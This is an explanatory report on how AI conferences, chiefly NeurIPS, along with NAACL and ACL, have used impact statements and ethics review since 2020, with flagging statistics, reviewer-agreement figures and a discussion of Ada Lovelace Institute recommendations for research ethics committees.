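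AI companies may soon have outside auditors as well as evaluators. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement carries out a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. If those standards cover research review, auditors could check whether a company follows its own rules, including unpublished ones.

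## Impact statements and ethics review at AI conferences

Company researchers publish much of their work at conferences, where people from other institutions decide which papers to accept. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) found that 39% of the 1,898 papers NeurIPS accepted in 2020 had at least one company author. Conference rules therefore apply to a lot of research that a university ethics committee may never see.

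NeurIPS has used both impact statements, in which authors describe the good and bad effects their work may have on society, and ethics reviews, in which specialists comment on papers that someone has flagged as worrying. The Ada Lovelace Institute report confuses the two when it says that the 2020 conference had "a set of reviewers who specifically evaluated these impact statements". Ethics reviewers read only 13 of the more than 9,000 papers submitted that year.

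### The 2020 impact statements

In *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Ofer quoted the call, which told authors to discuss "both positive and negative outcomes" of their work. Those with very theoretical papers could write that the question did not apply to them.

According to the Ada Lovelace Institute report, some researchers objected that the statements were a burden and would turn into a box-ticking exercise. They also worried that the rule would discourage certain kinds of research, and that nobody could sensibly predict the social effects of a theorem.

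Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10% of papers effectively opted out. The rate was 2% for papers on applications and 25% for theory papers, so three quarters of theory papers included a statement even though theorists were allowed to skip it. The average statement had 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, had 4,337 words.

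The box-ticking complaint has some support here, since many authors wrote very little. They also leaned towards the positive, with words meaning "positive" appearing 4.6 times in an average statement and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times. Words for "strength" were about twice as common as words for "limitation". Counting words is a crude method, because a serious warning and a dismissive mention count the same. Ashurst and colleagues did find some authors who had investigated the risks thoroughly, and they note that this was the first year, with little guidance and few examples to follow.

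The fear about putting people off is harder to test. A study of accepted papers cannot find the projects that researchers dropped.

### From requirement to checklist

The organisers of NeurIPS 2021 surveyed authors, who said they wanted more guidance and more freedom in how they discussed the impact of their work on society. NeurIPS then replaced the compulsory impact statement with a checklist. One item was whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society, and they could answer no without risking rejection.

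In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues found a discussion of societal impact in 768 of the papers accepted in 2021, or 32.9%, compared with roughly 90% the year before. They searched for phrases such as "societal impact", which could miss some discussions, but they found none in the dozen papers they read that lacked these phrases.

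The voluntary statements were slightly shorter than those from 2020, with a median of 113 words in the main paper against 136. Liu and colleagues also read a random sample of 231 statements. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce the harm they described, and 2% reported one already put into practice. About 36% discussed benefits, although NeurIPS had asked about harms. In 8%, the authors said that theoretical work had no social impact.

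The drop suggests that authors wrote most of the 2020 statements because NeurIPS required them. It is less clear that society lost much, since many of the statements were thin. Ashurst and colleagues thought authors had little reason to engage deeply and some reason to play down harms, and the checklist did not change either incentive.

### How ethics review began

Ethics review starts when a technical reviewer flags a paper for a possible ethical problem. Ethics reviewers then read the paper and comment on it. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, weighs their comments alongside the technical reviews. Difficult cases go to the conference chairs.

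In 2020 only flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to the ethics reviewers, so they received just 13. The chairs rejected four of these on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as discussing the risks more clearly or removing a problematic dataset.

Liu and colleagues appear to be mistaken in writing that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021. The 2020 call quoted by Ofer allowed rejection for ethical considerations "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", and VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) also reported the four rejections. Liu and colleagues may have been thinking of poor impact statements rather than unethical studies.

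### The 2021 reviews in detail

*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest account of the process, written by the people who ran it that year. They wanted reviews to be "educational, not prohibitive", so they sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, including papers likely to fail on technical grounds. They recruited 105 reviewers and aimed to assign two to each flagged paper.

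Technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions (2.9%) for ethics review. The most common concerns were harmful applications (52 papers) and privacy and security (51). The ethics reviewers usually just asked the authors to discuss a risk more fully, but sometimes they wanted a new experiment, a different dataset or limits on who could get the code.

The chairs accepted eight papers conditionally, and all eight eventually got in. They rejected another paper because its authors could not have made the necessary changes before the deadline. A separate track for datasets joined the process late. Reviewers flagged ten papers in that track, and the chairs rejected one partly for ethical reasons.

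Liu and colleagues note that nobody checked whether authors had followed the ethics reviewers' advice unless their papers had been conditionally accepted. Authors replied to 31% of the 452 ethics reviews.

NeurIPS also ran an experiment that year in which two committees judged the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three of the 42 papers flagged in total. If they had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been 23 × 22 ÷ 882, or about 0.6 papers. So reviewers were responding to something in the papers, but whether a paper got an ethics review still depended heavily on who read it.

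The specialist ethics reviewers were more consistent. When two of them read the same paper, both saw an issue in about 39% of cases, neither did in about 35%, and they disagreed in the remaining quarter. If they had answered at random, at the same overall rates, they would have disagreed about half the time. They disagreed in about 35% of cases over whether the authors had adequately acknowledged the problem.

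The weak point was how technical reviewers flagged papers. Some flagged papers only because the results were badly presented. Others missed papers on generating faces and voices, and papers that used datasets their makers had withdrawn, including the Duke University campus videos. The chairs found the missed papers late in the process by searching the submissions for keywords. Bengio and colleagues recommended doing these searches systematically and training reviewers better.

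### What has happened at NeurIPS since

| Year | Papers flagged | Share of submissions | Ethics reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2021 (main track) | 265 | 2.9% | 105 |
| 2022 | 474 or 500 | 4.4% or 4.6% | 128 |
| 2023 | 502 | 3.8% | 396 |
| 2024 | 958 | 5.5% | 377 |
| 2025 | No figure given | – | 641 |

NeurIPS has published two different counts of the papers flagged in 2022. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reported 419 in the main track and 81 in the datasets track. A year later, NeurIPS (2023) gave the figures as 362 and 112 in a table it called preliminary, and did not explain the change.

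Whether reviewers flagged fewer datasets papers in 2023 than in 2022 depends on which 2022 count is used. The 2023 organisers were "heartened" by a fall from 112 to 107, but the earlier count for 2022 was 81, which would make 107 an increase. The share of datasets papers flagged fell on either count, because the track had more than doubled in size.

Many of the flags in 2022 were false alarms. Luccioni and colleagues found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419 main-track papers. In the datasets track, they confirmed problems in 31 papers and judged 25 of these serious. The ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for another four, though the track's own chairs made the final decision.

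In the 2023 post, NeurIPS also mistakenly divided that year's counts for each area of concern by 362, the total for 2022, instead of 395. These are the corrected main-track percentages, using the 2023 post's counts for both years. The 2023 percentages add up to more than 100% because reviewers could name several areas.

| Area of concern | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 13.0% | 30.9% |
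| Privacy and security | 17.4% | 23.0% |
| Inadequate evaluation of data or algorithms | 9.7% | 21.0% |
| Inappropriate applications and impact | 13.0% | 19.2% |
| Research integrity | 15.5% | 15.9% |
| Responsible research practice | 8.3% | 15.4% |
| Breach of the NeurIPS Code of Ethics | New in 2023 | 13.4% |
| Legal compliance | 4.7% | 9.9% |

NeurIPS said that reviewers had flagged discrimination and bias at nearly triple the previous rate. The correct multiple is about 2.4, and some of that increase comes from a change in the reviewers' form. In 2022 reviewers named no area for 80 papers and chose "I don't know" for 38. In 2023 they had to name at least one area.

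Flagging then nearly doubled, to 958 of 17,491 submissions, according to the NeurIPS (2024) fact sheet. Researchers may have submitted more work that raised ethical concerns, or reviewers may have flagged papers more readily. The fact sheet does not give the number of confirmed problems or rejections, which would help decide between these explanations.

NeurIPS (2025) listed 641 ethics reviewers for 2025 but gave no count of flagged papers. The chairs' long accounts of that year's reviewing, NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) and *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025), have no ethics figures either. In 2021, however, NeurIPS published almost exactly the kind of figures that the Ada Lovelace Institute wants from companies.

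NeurIPS (2026) set out the current rules in a call for ethics reviewers. The main programme committee alone decides whether to accept a paper, while ethics reviewers advise it and suggest changes. The committee may reject a paper that has "grossly violated" the conference's Code of Ethics, but expects to do so rarely. This answers a question that people asked in 2022 and that Luccioni and colleagues left open that year: whether ethical problems alone could get a technically sound paper rejected. Chen and Lakkaraju (2024), who chaired that year's ethics review, had announced nearly the same rules.

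NeurIPS does not tell the public which papers reviewers have flagged. Authors can choose whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. The Ada Lovelace Institute authors criticise some of the same secrecy in companies, but NeurIPS has a better excuse, because there are so many false alarms that a public label would often embarrass people who had done nothing wrong.

### Other conferences

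Language technology conferences have run ethics review differently. At the 2021 meeting of NAACL, the North American branch of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), reviewers sent 143 of 1,797 main-track papers (8%) to the ethics committee, almost three times the NeurIPS rate for the same year (NAACL, 2021). The gap does not prove that NAACL's reviewers were stricter, because language researchers often work with things people have written. NAACL's ethics chairs also removed mistaken flags before asking anyone for a full review.

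ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) describe a similar filter. Of 391 flagged papers, the chairs thought 75 needed a full ethics review. One reviewer and one chair then assessed each paper that received a review. They recommended rejecting four papers and found major issues in 27 and minor issues in 24.

Authors in this field have their papers reviewed in a shared system before choosing a conference, so only some of these papers went to ACL. ACL accepted three of the seven papers submitted to it with major issues, after considering the authors' responses and the advice of senior area chairs. The programme chairs also checked accepted papers to make sure the authors had taken the ethics review into account. In 2021, NeurIPS had made this check only for conditionally accepted papers.

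Papers with the same ethical problem could therefore get a full review at one conference and a quick look from a chair at another, which supports the charge of unevenness. But the NeurIPS experiment found great variation between two committees at one conference with the same rules, so a common rulebook would not be enough to fix the unevenness.

### Whether conferences act too late

NAACL's program chairs came to doubt that a conference should do ethics review at all. In *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), they argued that researchers have already finished the study by the time they submit a paper. An IRB can spend months discussing a study's plans with the researchers, while a conference has weeks. The chairs also felt unqualified to judge copyright and websites' terms of service. They wanted to leave human-subjects questions to IRBs and legal questions to universities'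 and companies' lawyers, and to treat an institution's approval as sufficient.

They are right about the timing, since a conference cannot undo a breach of privacy and rejecting a paper does not remove code its authors have already put online. But relying on institutions' approval would let through much of the research that worries the Ada Lovelace Institute. Stanford's IRB, which could not weigh effects on society, approved Wang and Kosinski's study, and many company projects never go to an IRB. The NAACL chairs saw part of this difficulty and suggested that ACL might set up a standing board for authors whose institutions had none. Another reason Luccioni and colleagues did not require IRB approval at NeurIPS was that access to IRBs varies greatly between countries.

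Stanford's Ethics and Society Review handles the timing problem better because its panel questions researchers while they can still change the project. Most submitters in the pilot felt that the review had influenced their design, and they also asked for more training and support in thinking about social risks. But the panel has no authority over a team at Google or Microsoft that pays for its own research and may still want to publish at NeurIPS.

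A late check can also encourage earlier ones, if researchers expect to face it. Luccioni and colleagues say that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford said the NeurIPS process helped prompt their own reviews. This is the organisers' view of their own influence, but it is plausible, because a lab has good reason to look for problems before a conference does.

### Rewards, requirements and rejection

In Recommendation 7 of its report, the Ada Lovelace Institute builds on this idea by asking conferences, journals and funders to require impact statements and to reward papers that handle ethical questions especially well. The institute draws on work by the Partnership on AI, which had proposed that peer reviewers consider a paper's consequences and that a separate, multidisciplinary group assess risky papers. In 2022 the two organisations and CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, published *A Culture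 of Ethical AI*, a report on how conference organisers could encourage ethical reflection.

The NeurIPS record partly supports the recommendation. Requiring a statement clearly made more people write one, but most of them did not write a careful one. There is no comparable evidence about rewards. The Ada Lovelace Institute authors acknowledge that conference reviewers are unpaid, often lack clear standards, and will need training. The disagreement over which papers to flag supports this.

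Under Recommendation 1, RECs would also ask for impact statements, at the start of a project. Researchers would describe likely benefits and harms, possible misuse, and limits such as findings that rest on assumptions about one part of the world. They would also have to complete training in impact assessment before they could receive funding or ethics approval. Workshop participants disagreed about this proposal, and some did not want a REC to reject research because of its impact statement.

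NeurIPS has found some middle ground between the policing that some participants feared and impact statements that nobody reads. In 2020 and 2021, its chairs rejected five main-track papers on ethical grounds and accepted 15 on condition that the authors made changes. RECs could do the same, since they already ask researchers to change their plans before approving them. They would have to be more cautious than a conference about rejecting work outright, because they would be judging its effects on society before anyone had built the model or seen the results.
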